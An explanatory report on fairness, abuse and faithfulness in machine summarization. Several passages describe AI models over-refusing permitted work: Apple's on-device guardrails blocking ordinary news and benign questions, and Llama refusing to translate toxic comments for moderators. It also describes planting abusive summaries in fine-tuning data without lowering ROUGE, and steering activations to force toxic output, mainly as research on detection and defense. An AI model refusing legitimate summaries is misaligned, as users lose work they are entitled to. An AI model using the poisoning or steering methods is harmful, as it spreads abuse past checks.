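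Dash and colleagues had eight extractive algorithms each choose 50 tweets from three collections. Women had written 56% of the 488 tweets about the #MeToo movement, but their share of the chosen tweets ranged from 40% to 68%, depending on the algorithm. Neutral tweets made up 7% of a collection about the 2016 US election, and one algorithm chose none of them. The groups' tweets were similar in quality, judged by their informative words and overlap with human summaries, so quality did not explain the differences.

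In a collection of 4,037 tweets about the allergy drug Claritin, only women mentioned heart palpitations and shortness of breath. A summary with too few of the women's tweets could therefore omit a medical warning.

Researchers later studied dialect. An algorithm that favors common words, for instance, could leave out people who write in a less common dialect. Zhang and colleagues describe a 2021 method by Vijay Keswani and Elisa Celis that uses an existing summarizer to produce a summary with a wider range of dialects. *Fairness for Whom?*, also from 2021, examined how readers perceive fairness in summaries.

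Zhang and colleagues then tested nine language models, all now old, on tweets, reviews, debates and court hearings. The words of an abstractive summary have no single author, so the researchers used software to match them to each group's texts by wording or meaning. GPT-4's summaries were unfair under the 80% rule for 39% of the Yelp review sets, 75% of the Amazon ones and 97% of the US Supreme Court excerpts. The number of groups probably explains part of this range, because every group or speaker had to reach the threshold. The Yelp reviews had three groups, the Amazon reviews had five, and a court excerpt could have ten speakers.

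Human summaries did poorly too. Software that matched single words rated 95% of human summaries of Amazon reviews as unfair, compared with 68% of GPT-3.5's, and the researchers concluded that the human summaries were less fair. But BARTScore, a model-based measure that agreed well with human judgments in the researchers' own checks, rated 92% of the human summaries and 93% of GPT-3.5's as unfair. For Yelp reviews, its figures were 56% and 64%. Human summaries are therefore a doubtful standard of fairness, but it isn't clear that they are worse than machine summaries.

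### Speakers in the European Parliament

A debate summary has to include each view and credit it to the right person. Cunningham, Cross and Greene (2025), in *Fair Representation in Parliamentary Summaries*, tested this with 1,242 speeches from 50 European Parliament debates held in 2005 and 2006. They chose that period because the Parliament later stopped publishing official translations of its transcripts. Five models summarized each debate in English, once from the original languages and once from the official English translation.

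To check attribution, the researchers gave another model, Qwen3, each summary but not the debate itself, and had it reconstruct what each speaker had said, including the issue, position, arguments and proposals. They then used BERTScore to compare each reconstruction with the original speech. If a summary left out a speaker or attributed their argument to someone else, the reconstruction would be empty or wrong.

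In a made-up debate, swapping two speakers' opinions lowered the whole summary's ordinary BERTScore only from 0.79 to 0.72, while a legitimate paraphrase lowered it to 0.62. When the researchers scored each speaker separately, the paraphrase scored higher than the swap, as it should, but only by 0.56 to 0.50. Three experts also checked Qwen3's reconstructions for 30 speakers and judged 96% of them accurate and complete.

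Speaking order mattered most. When simply asked for a summary, the two Claude models represented early speakers best, while Phi-4 and Gemma 3 favored late speakers and left out many in the middle. GPT-5 had the weakest order effect, and adding an instruction to give all speakers equal attention did not significantly change it.

The researchers had more success with a procedure that splits the task into stages:

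1. The model summarizes each speech separately under fixed headings, such as issue, position, argument and proposal.
2. It combines all the positions into one summary, and does the same for the issues, the arguments and the proposals.
3. It merges these four summaries into the final one.

The next table shows the scores that the study's regression coefficients imply for speakers at the start, middle and end of a debate. A higher score means a closer match to what the speaker said.

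| Model | Start, plain request | Middle | End | Start, in stages | Middle | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.50 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.44 | 0.47 | 0.41 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.46 | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.26 | 0.28 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.35 | 0.18 | 0.20 | 0.26 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| Phi-4 14B | 0.14 | 0.08 | 0.19 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.13 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.09 | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |

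For Claude Sonnet 4, the gap between early speakers and those in the middle shrank from 0.28 to 0.12 because the model represented middle speakers better and early speakers less well. For Haiku 4.5, most of the improvement in fairness came from representing early speakers less well. Phi-4's scores for speakers in the middle nearly doubled but remained low.

The Claude models also represented speeches in English better than those in other languages, and the staged procedure did little to change this. The gap remained even when the models worked from the official English translations. The researchers suggest that these translations had already lost detail, since the Parliament's translators often worked through a third language. The measurement may also explain part of the gap, because it compared an English reconstruction with a speech in a language such as Estonian, and such comparisons are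 less reliable for languages with little training data.

The Claude models also included more of what left-of-center speakers said, and so did Phi-4 once the staged procedure had reduced its order effect. The difference arose mostly because the models left out more of what other speakers said, rather than because they attributed false statements to them. The party analysis adjusted for speaking order but not for language or length of speech, so it doesn't establish that the models responded to the speakers' politics.

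### Minority opinions in public consultations

*Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025) examined summaries of ordinary people's opinions. For each of ten questions, 300 Americans wrote their views and 18 models summarized them. To look more closely at minorities, the researchers collected 1,000 new opinions on each of two questions: whether President Trump's tariffs would help the country, and how AI had changed people's lives.

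They defined a minority in two ways. The first was to ask people whether their opinion differed from that of most Americans. The second used software that converted each opinion into a vector representing its meaning, grouped the opinions by stance or topic, and looked for unusual ones within each group. For an opinion *x* with *k* nearest neighbors *y*, the score was

LOF(*x*) = (1/*k*) Σ density(*y*) / density(*x*)

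The density is high when many similar opinions lie close by. A score well above 1 means that *x* is more isolated than its neighbors. For the tariff question, the researchers treated the 10% of each stance group with the highest scores as the minority.

A small model trained on people's ratings then scored how well each summary represented each opinion, from 0 to 1. Opinions that their holders described as minority views scored up to 0.08 lower than the rest on tariffs and about 0.02 lower on AI. Opinions that the software had picked out scored an average of 0.03 lower on tariffs and 0.04 lower on AI. Across all ten original questions, the average gap was 0.036, compared with 0.001 for opinions chosen at random. This gap ranged from 0.031 to 0.040 across the 18 models, so choosing a different model would hardly have helped.

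The gaps are consistent but small, and the scoring model's ratings correlated only moderately with people's (about 0.48). The model might also underrate unusual opinions because its training data contained few of them.

Fewer than 10% of the people who met either definition of a minority met both. One person who felt out of step had written that it was too early to judge the tariffs, a view many others shared. Another had written about using AI to ferment kombucha, which was rare, but didn't feel like part of a minority.

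Unlike the Parliament study, this study found no consistent effect of order when it tested two of the models, although *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) cites it as evidence of such an effect. The tasks may explain the different results. This study used a pool of short anonymous opinions, in which another person often makes the same point, whereas the Parliament study checked whether each named speaker got credit.

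### Political balance across several articles

Summaries that combine news articles have a similar problem, but with outlets instead of speakers. *When Bigger Isn't Better* used articles about 181 events, each covered by left, center and right outlets. It measured equal representation by the gap between the political leanings with the largest and smallest shares of sentences. It measured proportional representation by how far the summary's mix of leanings was from that of the articles.

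Medium-sized models (Gemma 3 12B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen2.5 7B) usually gave the most balanced results across five measures, which also covered neutral tone and the treatment of people and organizations, so larger models were not reliably fairer. When left, center and right articles were equally common in the source, the center's share of the summaries was only 4% to 22%, instead of 33%. In some model families, the direction of the slant changed with size. For example, the left's share was 54% with the smallest Qwen model and 27% with the largest.

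The low figures for the center may come partly from the classifier, which labeled the summaries but not the articles. If it rarely chose "center", the result would be the same. The study also left out the large commercial models, so its finding on model size may not apply to them.

### Remedies and their costs

Some remedies require a label for each author's social group. Dash and colleagues built three algorithms that guarantee each group a set share of the chosen tweets, and reported that the summaries were about as good as those of existing methods. But the labels are hard to get. Annotators could agree with certainty on the author's gender for only 488 of 3,982 #MeToo tweets, though organizations had written some of the others.

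Zhang and colleagues tried simpler changes with GPT-3.5. Raising the temperature, which makes the wording more random, made summaries of the Claritin tweets fairer but harder to read. Three-sentence summaries were fairer than those with one or five sentences. Adding a definition of fairness to the prompt reduced the share of unfair summaries from 51% to 47% for Claritin and from 73% to 67% for the election tweets, but hardly changed it for Yelp reviews. The definition also made the remaining shortfalls less even between genders.

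In *REFER*, Huang, Fayek and Zhang (2025) prompted the model to count before summarizing. Given eight reviews, for example, it must work out how many are positive and how many are negative, then reflect those numbers in the summary. The idea comes from research showing that people reason better about "3 out of 8" than about abstract probabilities.

Counting worked best when the prompt also asked for step-by-step reasoning. With GPT-4o mini, it lowered the share of unfair review summaries from 55% to 51%, and with Llama 3 70B from 58% to 56%. It often made Llama 3 8B's summaries less fair. In one example, that model summarized without counting first. Giving models the true counts worked better than having them count, but this requires knowing the counts in advance.

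The results for political tweets are harder to interpret, because almost every model and prompt had the same rate of unfair summaries, 66.7%. The study used three equal batches of sources: one balanced, one with three liberal tweets for every conservative one, and one with the reverse ratio. If the software had scored every summary as an even split, only the balanced batch would have passed. That would give an unfair rate of 66.7% and an average shortfall of 8.3%, close to the 8.4% to 8.9% the study reports. Either the models wrote nearly even summaries of lopsided sources, which underrepresents the larger side, or the software couldn't detect the imbalance. A separate measure, which classified individual sentences, did find improvements for most of the larger models.

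Another option is to generate several summaries and have a model pick the fairest. In *When Bigger Isn't Better*, this made Llama's summaries more equal, made Gemma's worse on most measures and left Qwen's about the same.

Giving each side its own summary reduces the competition for space. Deas and McKeown (2024), in *Summarization of Opinionated Political Documents with Varied Perspectives*, gave 11 models a mix of left- and right-leaning passages on one issue and asked for a separate summary of each side. Political science students rated GPT-4o's summaries higher than the human-written ones, which were about half as long. Still, all the models had trouble staying faithful to the intended side. Someone also has to decide in advance what the sides are, and a resident who wants to move the library to a smaller building may fit neither.

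### Should a summary keep a rare view?

Rarity alone doesn't justify including an opinion in a summary. Almost any comment is unusual in some detail, and software that selects the most isolated 10% of each group will find a minority even where everyone broadly agrees. A summary of how AI has changed people's lives loses little by omitting one person's remark about kombucha. If it gave every such remark a sentence, readers would learn less about what most people said and might mistake one person's view for a common one.

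But a rule based only on numbers would also drop the heart palpitations if just one patient had reported them. Public consultations are often held to find such information. US agencies must respond to significant comments on proposed regulations, and a comment's significance depends on what it contains, not on how many people sent it. *DOCKET* (2026), a study of these comments, found that companies mostly wrote about costs, law firms about legal authority and unions about safety. No single group raised every concern, so a summary that left out a small group could omit a whole subject.

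Proportional rules can leave room for rare but important comments. *Algorithmic Approaches to Opinion Selection for Online Deliberation* (2026) describes choosing seven opinions to represent everyone in a discussion. Two very popular opinions may be enough to satisfy a common standard of proportionality, which leaves the other five places unconstrained. The study treats this as a weakness and favors a stricter standard, under which each chosen opinion represents about the same number of people. But a council that wants to learn of problems it has overlooked could give some of those places to rare comments that matter.

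A reasonable test for including a comment is whether it could change the decision. If one resident points out that the Elm Street library is the only public building nearby with a wheelchair ramp, the summary should include that comment, even if the other 99 are about books and money. It should also say that only one person raised the point, so the council doesn't mistake it for a widespread complaint.

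## Abusive language and the filtering of unsafe output

A summary of the comments in a neighborhood group can repeat the commenters' insults or add new ones. Many companies run their models' output through a safety filter to prevent this. But filters also flag careful writing about crime, death and prejudice, so they can block or distort summaries that readers need.

### How abuse gets into a summary

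Machine translation researchers distinguish toxicity in the source from added toxicity, which appears only in the translation. Toxicity here means insults, hate speech, profanity and similar language. Slator's *Meta Toxicity in Multilingual MT at Scale* cites a 2022 Meta study, which argued that a translation system should translate toxic language adequately but never add any.

Researchers from Meta and the Polytechnic University of Catalonia translated 472,991 English sentences about people of different ages, religions, abilities and other traits into 164 languages, then searched the translations for words on lists of toxic terms. The rate of added toxicity ranged from 0% to 5% across languages and tended to be highest for those with little training data. Much of it came from mistranslations and hallucinations.

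The distinction also applies to summaries. But unlike a translator, who has to render the whole text, a summarizer chooses what to include, so repeating abuse can be a fault even when the summary repeats it accurately.

| Is the source abusive? | Is the summary abusive? | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | The summary carried the abuse over. |
| No | Yes | The model added the abuse. |
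| Yes | No | The summary omitted, described or softened the abuse. |

This comparison would miss a new insult in a summary if the source was already abusive. It would also miss the difference between reporting a commenter's insult and stating it as fact.

Models can add abusive language to summaries because they learn from web pages that contain it. They may also produce disturbing text when they have nothing to summarize. Marinova, Petrova and colleagues found this with a BART-based news summarizer, described in *Monitoring Fact Preservation, Grammatical Consistency and Ethical Behavior* (2021). When its input was a row of asterisks, it produced a first-person passage about having to go to work and not kill someone. The system tended to keep writing until it reached its set length, even if the source was blank.

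In response, the team rejected sources that were shorter than the intended summary, were gibberish, or covered unfamiliar topics. They also checked the output for bad words. Given a blank or garbled web page, a current model would probably reply that there was nothing to summarize, but automatic systems still collect such pages, so checking the source remains sensible.

Corrupted training data is a third cause. Companies often adapt a general model by training it further on a small collection of documents and summaries. If someone has planted abusive summaries of ordinary documents in that collection, the model can learn to write more of them. A standard quality test may not reveal the problem, because the model's ROUGE scores can stay normal.

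### How often it happens

There is little evidence on abusive language in machine-written summaries. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (2022), which introduced the HELM benchmark, scored the output of models from that period for toxicity on many tasks, including news summarization. It used Perspective API, a Google tool that rates how toxic a text is. The paper acknowledged that it had no precise definition of toxicity and that judging toxicity well requires more context.

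HELM's scores are also hard to compare with others and are now mainly of historical interest. According to *On the Challenges of Using Black-Box APIs for Toxicity Evaluation in Research* (2023), HELM used Perspective's score for the first relevant section of a text, while the usual method uses the score for the whole text.

More recent models rarely seem to add abusive language. *On the Trustworthiness of Generative Foundation Models* (2025) found low toxicity scores for most models, both open and proprietary, with some extreme cases. That test covered text generation in general. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (Braun, Eickhoff and Bahrainian, 2025) tested how 13 open models from the Llama 3, Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 families summarize news articles, short chats and scientific papers.

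The researchers wanted to know whether they could control a summary's properties, including its toxicity, by steering the model. They recorded the model's internal numbers, called activations, for 100 pairs of texts that differed mainly in toxicity. The average difference within the pairs gave them a steering vector, **s**. While the model wrote, they changed its activations **a** to

**a′** = **a** + *λ***s**

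where *λ* sets the strength of the push. On news articles, the smallest Llama model's summaries had an average toxicity score of 0.00 without steering and 0.00 at *λ* = 1. A prompt that encouraged toxic language raised the score only to 0.01. At *λ* = 2 it reached 0.10, but the quality of the writing fell sharply, and stronger steering often produced loops of toxic words instead of a summary. Steering and prompting together could produce toxic summaries that were still readable. Braun and colleagues think the models' safety training explains their resistance.

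These sources probably contained little abuse, so the experiment mostly shows that the models did not add any. The experiment was also too small to detect rare cases. The researchers usually tested 250 articles per setting. If one summary in 1,000 were abusive, 250 summaries would have about a 78% chance of containing none.

The results are very different when the source itself is harmful. In *Understanding LLM Behavior When Encountering User-Supplied Harmful Content in Harmless Tasks*, Chu, Qu and colleagues (2026) gave nine models 1,357 harmful texts written by another model. The texts fell into ten categories, such as hate, harassment, self-harm and violence. The researchers asked each model to do nine ordinary tasks with every text, including translating, polishing and summarizing it. They then used OpenAI's Moderation API, a safety classifier, to check the output for harmful content.

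On average, the classifier rated 40% of the summaries as harmful, compared with 51% of the translations. Qwen3's rate for summaries was 74%. Nearly all the harmful material in the summaries came from the source, with an average groundedness score of 4.96 on a scale of 1 to 5. The next table shows, for five of the categories, how many of the nine tasks led to harmful output for an average text.

| Type of source | Average of nine models | GPT-5.2 | Gemini 3 Pro | Qwen3 |
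|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate | 0.9 | 1.4 | 1.9 | 1.7 |
| Hate with threats | 1.4 | 2.3 | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Harassment | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 3.8 |
| Harassment with threats | 2.0 | 4.6 | 4.2 | 4.7 |
| Graphic violence | 4.8 | 6.4 | 7.2 | 6.0 |

The models reproduced hate less often than any other category. Newer models sometimes produced harmful output more often than older ones. Across all categories and tasks, 36% of GPT-5.2's output was harmful, compared with 22% of GPT-4 Turbo's and 4% of Llama 3's.

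An accurate summary of a hateful text could count as harmful output, so the 40% figure is not an error rate. The test also used only harmful sources, which is far from ordinary use. The classifier was imperfect too. In a check on 600 responses, the best classifiers matched human labels about 80% of the time. Nobody seems to have measured how often summarizers repeat or add abuse in everyday use.

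### How a safety filter works

Some filters check only a model's output, while others check the source too. A typical filter for summaries works like this:

1. It splits the summary into sentences.
2. A classifier gives each sentence a score for each category of unsafe content.
3. The filter compares the scores with a threshold.
4. If any score reaches the threshold, the system blocks the summary, rewrites it, generates a new one or just records the problem.

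IBM's *Filtering foundation model content with AI guardrails* describes the first two steps. Its classifier considers the words in a sentence and the relationships among them, then estimates the likelihood that the sentence is inappropriate. In symbols, the filter flags a summary if

*p_c*(*sᵢ*) ≥ *τ_c* for any sentence *sᵢ* and any category *c*

where *p_c* is the classifier's score and *τ_c* is the threshold for that category. Here are some invented scores for a summary of the neighborhood comments:

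| Sentence | Score for hate |
|---|---|
| Residents complained about a noisy party on Mill Lane. | 0.01 |
| One commenter used a racist slur for the hosts, and several others objected. | 0.55 |
| A sentence that states the slur as a fact about the hosts | 0.98 |

A threshold of 0.5 would flag both the report of the slur and the slur, while 0.7 would flag only the slur. A higher threshold reduces false flags but lets more abuse through. *RealToxicityPrompts* (2020), an early test of toxic output, used a threshold of 0.5 and treated Perspective API scores as probabilities. Companies now often let developers choose how strict a filter is. Google Cloud, for example, offers relaxed, balanced and strict settings.

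The categories differ too. AWS, Amazon's cloud computing service, lists sexual content, violence, hate, insults, misconduct and attempts to manipulate the model through its prompt. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) grades chatbots' answers using 13 categories, including violent crimes, defamation, hate, specialized advice and elections. None of the 13 is for insults, so a sentence calling a mayor an idiot might not fit any of them. Such lists can also be a poor fit for summaries. A summary of a murder trial has to discuss a violent crime, which isn't dangerous in the way that a chatbot encouraging one is.

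After flagging a text, AWS's filter can block it and show a standard message in its place, or only report what it detected. In an example from Hyland's *Guardrail Strategy*, a guide to document-processing software, a user whose summarization request is blocked gets no summary, only a message asking them to "rephrase and submit again". That makes sense for a question to a chatbot, but it doesn't help someone who needs a summary of an existing document and can't change its wording.

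Generating a new summary may remove abusive language that the model added by chance. If the language came from the source, the next attempt is likely to contain it too. Rewriting the summary can remove it, but the rewriting model may also change the meaning.

Another option is to use the toxicity scores during training, so that the model learns to avoid toxic language. Cao, Shu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Sparse Rewards*, rewarded models for output with low Perspective scores and greatly reduced toxic text. They tested this by having models continue unfinished sentences, so the models had no source to report faithfully.

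### Finding abusive summaries in training data

Safety classifiers can also help repair a model that has learned from corrupted data. *Detect, Unlearn, Restore* (Thota and Nilizadeh, 2026) describes a three-stage method that first estimates how strongly each training example influenced the model and shortlists the top 20%. Next, Llama Guard 4, a safety classifier from Meta that covers hate, violence, threats and sexual content, checks the shortlisted summaries. The method treats a summary as suspicious if it is unsafe but its source is neutral, the same test as for added toxicity. Finally, further training makes the model less likely to write such summaries.

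The researchers tested the method on nine models after corrupting the training data themselves. When 10% of the examples were corrupt, 91% to 96% of the examples the method identified as toxic were in fact toxic. The reported recall, the share of toxic examples it found, was 89% to 94%. This figure seems to cover only the shortlist, which contained 76% to 83% of the toxic examples. If so, the method found about 68% to 78% of all toxic examples.

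The final stage removed the toxic behavior in 86% to 88% of cases and hardly changed the models' ROUGE scores. The study also used Llama Guard to check whether this repair had worked, so abuse that Llama Guard can't recognize could have escaped both checks. Thota and Nilizadeh acknowledge that a classifier's biases may affect the results. The study does not show how often anyone corrupts the training data of real summarizers.

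### Why most flags can be wrong

Safety filters, like detectors of factual errors, raise false alarms, and if abuse is rare, most flags can be wrong. Suppose 1,000 of a million summaries are abusive, and a filter catches 95% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the harmless ones. It would flag 950 abusive summaries and 9,990 harmless ones, so about 91% of its flags would be wrong.

- It correctly flags 950 of the 1,000 abusive summaries.
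- It wrongly flags 9,990 of the 999,000 harmless ones.
- Of the 10,940 flags in total, about 9% are right.

If *π* is the share of summaries that are abusive, *r* the share of those that the filter catches and *f* the share of harmless ones that it flags, the share of flags that are right is

precision = *πr* / [*πr* + (1 − *π*)*f*]

The same filter would look excellent in most published tests, because the test collections contain so much abuse. *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Harmful Contents in Long Input* (2025) uses three standard collections, in which 11%, 33% and 38% of the texts are toxic, offensive or hateful.

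| Share of texts that are abusive | Share of flags that are right |
|---|---|
| 38% | 98% |
| 11% | 92% |
| 1% | 49% |
| 0.1% | 9% |

The experiment with corrupted training data achieved its high precision under similar conditions, with about four in ten of the shortlisted examples being toxic. If only one summary in 1,000 were abusive, a filter that catches 95% of the abuse would have to wrongly flag fewer than one harmless summary in 1,000 for half its flags to be right.

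False flags matter less if the system only records flagged summaries for a person to check, although someone would have to read 10,940 summaries to find the 950 abusive ones. If the system blocks every flagged summary, it removes 9,990 harmless ones and still misses 50 abusive ones.

False flags also affect some groups more than others. Marinova and colleagues cite 2021 research in which Albert Xu's team found that efforts to reduce toxic output can make language models less useful to marginalized groups, partly because classifiers mistake minority dialects for toxic language. That research did not cover summaries, but if a filter wrongly removed comments written in a dialect before a council summarized them, the summary would leave out those residents' opinions. Anyone who uses a filter for this purpose should measure its rate of false flags for each dialect as well as overall.

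### When a summary needs to report abuse

A summary of a hate-crime trial may need to mention what the attacker shouted, because those words can be the main evidence of the motive. Without them, the case might look like an ordinary street fight. A workplace complaint can raise the same problem, as in this invented source: "Dana Cole complained that her manager had told the team, 'Women are too stupid to run this depot.' Two colleagues confirmed it. The manager said he was joking."

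| Approach | Summary | Effect on the reader |
|---|---|---|
| Quoting | Dana Cole complained that her manager said, "Women are too stupid to run this depot." Two colleagues confirmed it, and he said he was joking. | Can judge the remark directly |
| Describing | Dana Cole complained that her manager insulted women's intelligence in front of the team. Two colleagues confirmed it, and he said he was joking. | Learns what kind of remark it was, but not the exact words |
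| Softening | Dana Cole complained about her manager's comments on staffing. Two colleagues confirmed them, and he said he was joking. | Gets the wrong idea of the complaint |
| Withholding | No summary is available for this complaint. | Has to read the original or do without |

The softened version is the least faithful of the three summaries, but it would probably get the lowest toxicity score. A system that rewrites a summary until it passes the filter could therefore produce a similarly unfaithful one. To prevent this, the system would also have to check the rewritten summary against the source.

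Quoting is best when the exact words matter, as they would to someone investigating a complaint. But models sometimes alter quotations, as the EBU study found, so an investigator should check them against the source. For most other readers, a description is enough if it makes clear who insulted whom and how seriously. A description also avoids repeating a slur to people who might be hurt by it.

Withholding a summary is harder to justify for abusive language than for dangerous instructions. Chu and colleagues argue that a model should stop when it finds harmful material, even if the task is harmless. They compare this to a professional code that requires translators to refuse material that could harm the public interest, such as texts on making weapons. The comparison is convincing for weapons, because instructions are just as dangerous in a summary that names their author. It is less convincing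 for insults, because a summary that attributes an insult to its author is only reporting the attack.

A summary can also leave out part of the source and note the omission. For the neighborhood group, it could end with "Two comments contained racist abuse and are not included here." Readers would then know about the abuse without having to read it.

### Refusals and Apple's looser setting

Models can also withhold a summary without a separate filter, because safety training teaches them to refuse certain requests. In *Over-Refusal and Representation Subspaces*, Maskey, Dras and Naseem (2026) define over-refusal as declining a safe request that resembles a harmful one. Their examples include refusing to translate a sensitive sentence or to analyze its sentiment.

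A model's refusal to process abusive text can hinder efforts to moderate it. *Translate, then Detect* (2025) describes a system that translates comments into English so that a classifier can check them for toxicity. A standard version of Llama 3.1 8B refused to translate some of the toxic comments, so they never reached the classifier. Further training on translation reduced refusals in every language tested. A similar model could also refuse to summarize reported comments for a moderator.

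Making a model refuse only when it should isn't simple. Chu and colleagues told six older models to check 94 hateful texts for safety before translating them. GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate of harmful output fell from 100% to 28%, and the other five models' rates fell below 5%. That is an improvement if the goal is to stop the spread of hate speech, but a moderator or court translator might need those texts translated.

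Such errors occur in ordinary apps that use Apple's on-device model, which is available to other companies as well. According to Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* documentation, the model's guardrails flag sensitive content in both the input and the output. In *Model Guardrails Too Restrictive?*, a 2025 thread on Apple's developer forum, a developer reported that the filter often rejected political news from mainstream outlets such as Politico, as well as any article about someone's death. The filter also rejected another developer's journal entry about a violent crime against a friend. In one test version of iOS 26, it blocked a question about the capital of France but allowed questions about the capitals of the fictional Gondor and Westeros. The next test version fixed this.

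An Apple employee recommended a looser setting for developers who summarize content such as news articles. The setting is meant for apps that transform text the user already has, where the model has less need to add sensitive material of its own. The employee warned that the setting doesn't suit every use and that the model might still refuse.

*Model w/ Guardrails Disabled Still Frequently Refuses to Summarize Text*, a thread from August 2025, describes refusals that continued after a developer switched to a looser guardrail setting. The filter errors stopped, but the model often replied with a sentence explaining why it couldn't summarize the article. In one case, it cited "unsafe content" about a politician's possible influence over the Federal Reserve. An Apple engineer cautioned that such explanations are not reliable error messages, and that software can't always distinguish a plain-text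 refusal from a real answer, so an app could display the refusal as the summary.

Developers still reported problems in 2026. In *False-positive guardrail blocks guided generation for sports data*, the filter blocked a question about the snooker player Judd Trump. The looser setting solved this for plain text, but it doesn't apply when an app asks for structured output, such as a summary divided into labeled fields. *Has something in FoundationModels guardrails changed recently?* describes requests that had worked a few weeks earlier but began failing around the release of iOS 26.5. On iOS 27, another developer got different results for identical requests to analyze a song.

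These reports can't show how often the filter makes mistakes, because developers whose apps work have little reason to post. Some who posted claimed that the filter blocked more than half of their requests, but they did not publish systematic tests. The reports do show that a filter can change after an app's release, so testing it once isn't enough. An app also needs something to display when it can't get a summary, and for a news article the original headline would do.

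## Methods for making summaries more faithful

Developers can reduce unsupported statements when they train a summarizer, while it writes, and after it has finished a draft.

| What developers can change | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Sources and their summaries | The same collection without unsupported summaries or phrases |
| Training goal | Pairs of summaries, one better supported than the other | A model that favors supported wording |
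| Generation | The source and the model's probabilities for the next word | New probabilities that depend more on the source |
| Selection | Several drafts | The draft with the best score |
| Correction | A draft and its source | An edited draft |
| Links to evidence | A summary and its source | The same summary, with a pointer from each sentence to its evidence |

### Removing unsupported training summaries

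Older systems trained on XSum learned to add facts that weren't in the source because the dataset's human-written summaries did the same. The obvious remedy is to remove such summaries before training. For *Enhancing Faithfulness in Abstractive Summarization via Span-Level Fine-Tuning*, Huang, Yan and colleagues (2025) had four small language models summarize news articles and chats, then used GPT-4o to mark every phrase that the source didn't support. GPT-4o marked at least one phrase in 47,678 of the 111,897 summaries (43%).

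Removing all of these would waste a lot of good text, since most of the words in a faulty summary were usually supported. The researchers therefore kept the faulty summaries and trained the models to avoid only the marked words. Their most effective method, unlikelihood training, uses these penalties:

faithful summary: −(1 − *ε*) Σ log *p*(*x*)

faulty summary: −*ε* Σ log(1 − *p*(*x*)), counting only the marked words

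Here *p*(*x*) is the probability the model gives to a word, and *ε* sets the weight of the faulty summaries. If the model gives an unsupported word a probability of 0.9, the penalty before weighting is 2.3. At a probability of 0.1, the penalty is only 0.1.

Unlikelihood training improved automatic faithfulness scores compared with training on the clean summaries alone. GPT-4o produced one of the three scores, so that score could share any mistakes GPT-4o made in the marking. In one chat, Pam needs someone to collect balloons from a store, and Robert tells her to text him the address. The model trained only on clean summaries wrote that Robert would provide the address, while the model given unlikelihood training correctly wrote that he had asked for it.

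Expert-written summaries can be bad training data too. In *Hallucination Detection-Guided Preference Optimization for Clinical Summarization*, Seethakantha, Thai and colleagues (2026) trained Llama 3.1 8B to write discharge instructions from notes on each patient's hospital stay, using instructions written by clinicians as examples. Clinicians counted 29 hallucinations in the test summaries before this training and 57 after. The clinicians who wrote the examples probably knew things about their patients that the notes didn't mention.

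### Rewarding supported summaries

Preference training needs pairs of better and worse summaries, which Seethakantha and colleagues made without human labels. The model wrote a summary, a detector flagged unsupported medical content, and the model revised the text. The revised version became the preferred summary and the original the rejected one. For each pair, training reduces

*L* = −log *σ*(*β*[Δ(*y*⁺) − Δ(*y*⁻)])

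where *y*⁺ is the preferred summary and *y*⁻ the rejected one. Δ is how much training has raised the log probability of a summary, *β* sets the strength of the effect, and *σ* turns any number into one between 0 and 1. The penalty falls as the model comes to favor *y*⁺.

This reduced hallucinations from 29 to 15, according to clinicians who didn't know which system had written each summary. Unsupported additions fell from 21 to 7, but statements that contradicted the notes stayed at 8. For Gemma 3 4B, the total fell only from 15 to 13.

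In *Optimising Factual Consistency in Summarisation via Preference Learning from Multiple Imperfect Metrics*, Ye, Santos-Rodriguez and Simpson (2026) also found that newer models gained less. They scored pairs of very similar summaries with two automatic checks, one based on entailment and one on similarity in meaning, and kept only the pairs on which both checks agreed. On XSum articles, BART's score on AlignScore, a different check, rose from 61.9 to 86.6, Llama 3.2 3B's from 86.1 to 88.7, and a small DeepSeek-R1 model's from 82.5 to 83.2.

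Developers can also create the rejected summaries by adding errors to good ones. *TrueBrief* (2026) describes replacing names with related but false ones and inserting unsupported details. This takes little effort, but Huang and colleagues argue that artificial errors often differ from those models make.

### Keeping generation close to the source

An early method of this kind was FAME, which Aralikatte and colleagues introduced in 2021. At each step, it adds a bonus *f* to the model's usual word scores *z*:

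*p*(next word) = softmax(*z* + *f*)

The Focus Attention Mechanism (FAME) adds a bonus to the model's word scores before the softmax function turns them into probabilities. The bonus is larger for words related to the part of the source that the model is using at that moment. FAME raised the average entailment score from 39.1 to 41.3 for a summarizer based on the language model RoBERTa, and from 43.6 to 44.8 for Pegasus. The gain for Pegasus was not statistically significant.

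FAME required extra training, but context-aware decoding, which *An Analysis of Decoding Methods for LLM-based Agents* (2025) describes, works with an existing model. It computes each word's probability with and without the source, then favors words that the source makes more likely. A common version uses

score(*y*) = (1 + *α*) log *p*(*y* | with source) − *α* log *p*(*y* | without source)

where *α* sets the strength. Suppose an article names Leo as the pope, but the model learned about the papacy before his election. With the article, the model gives "Leo" a probability of 0.45 and "Francis" 0.50. Without it, the figures are 0.01 and 0.90. If these are the only candidates and *α* is 0.5, the method raises the probability of "Leo" to 0.89.

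*Context-Fidelity Boosting* (2026) adds a bonus to words the source supports. In one version, the bonus is larger where the source changes the model's predictions more. The paper reports consistent improvements in the faithfulness of summaries and answers to questions.

These methods work best against outdated or invented names. They probably help less when a summary uses only words from the source but misstates how people or things are related, as in the claim that a school had lent the astronomer her telescope.

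### Choosing among several drafts

Beam search, a long-established way to generate text, develops several partial drafts at once, keeps the most probable ones, and returns the most probable complete draft. Ye and colleagues compared it with greedy decoding, which takes the most probable word at each step, and with random sampling. The table shows AlignScore results on XSum articles before any preference training.

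| Model | Beam search | Greedy decoding | Random sampling |
|---|---|---|---|
| BART | 61.9 | 58.9 | 19.2 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 86.1 | 83.6 | 67.3 |
| DeepSeek-R1 (7B version) | 82.5 | 80.5 | 60.2 |

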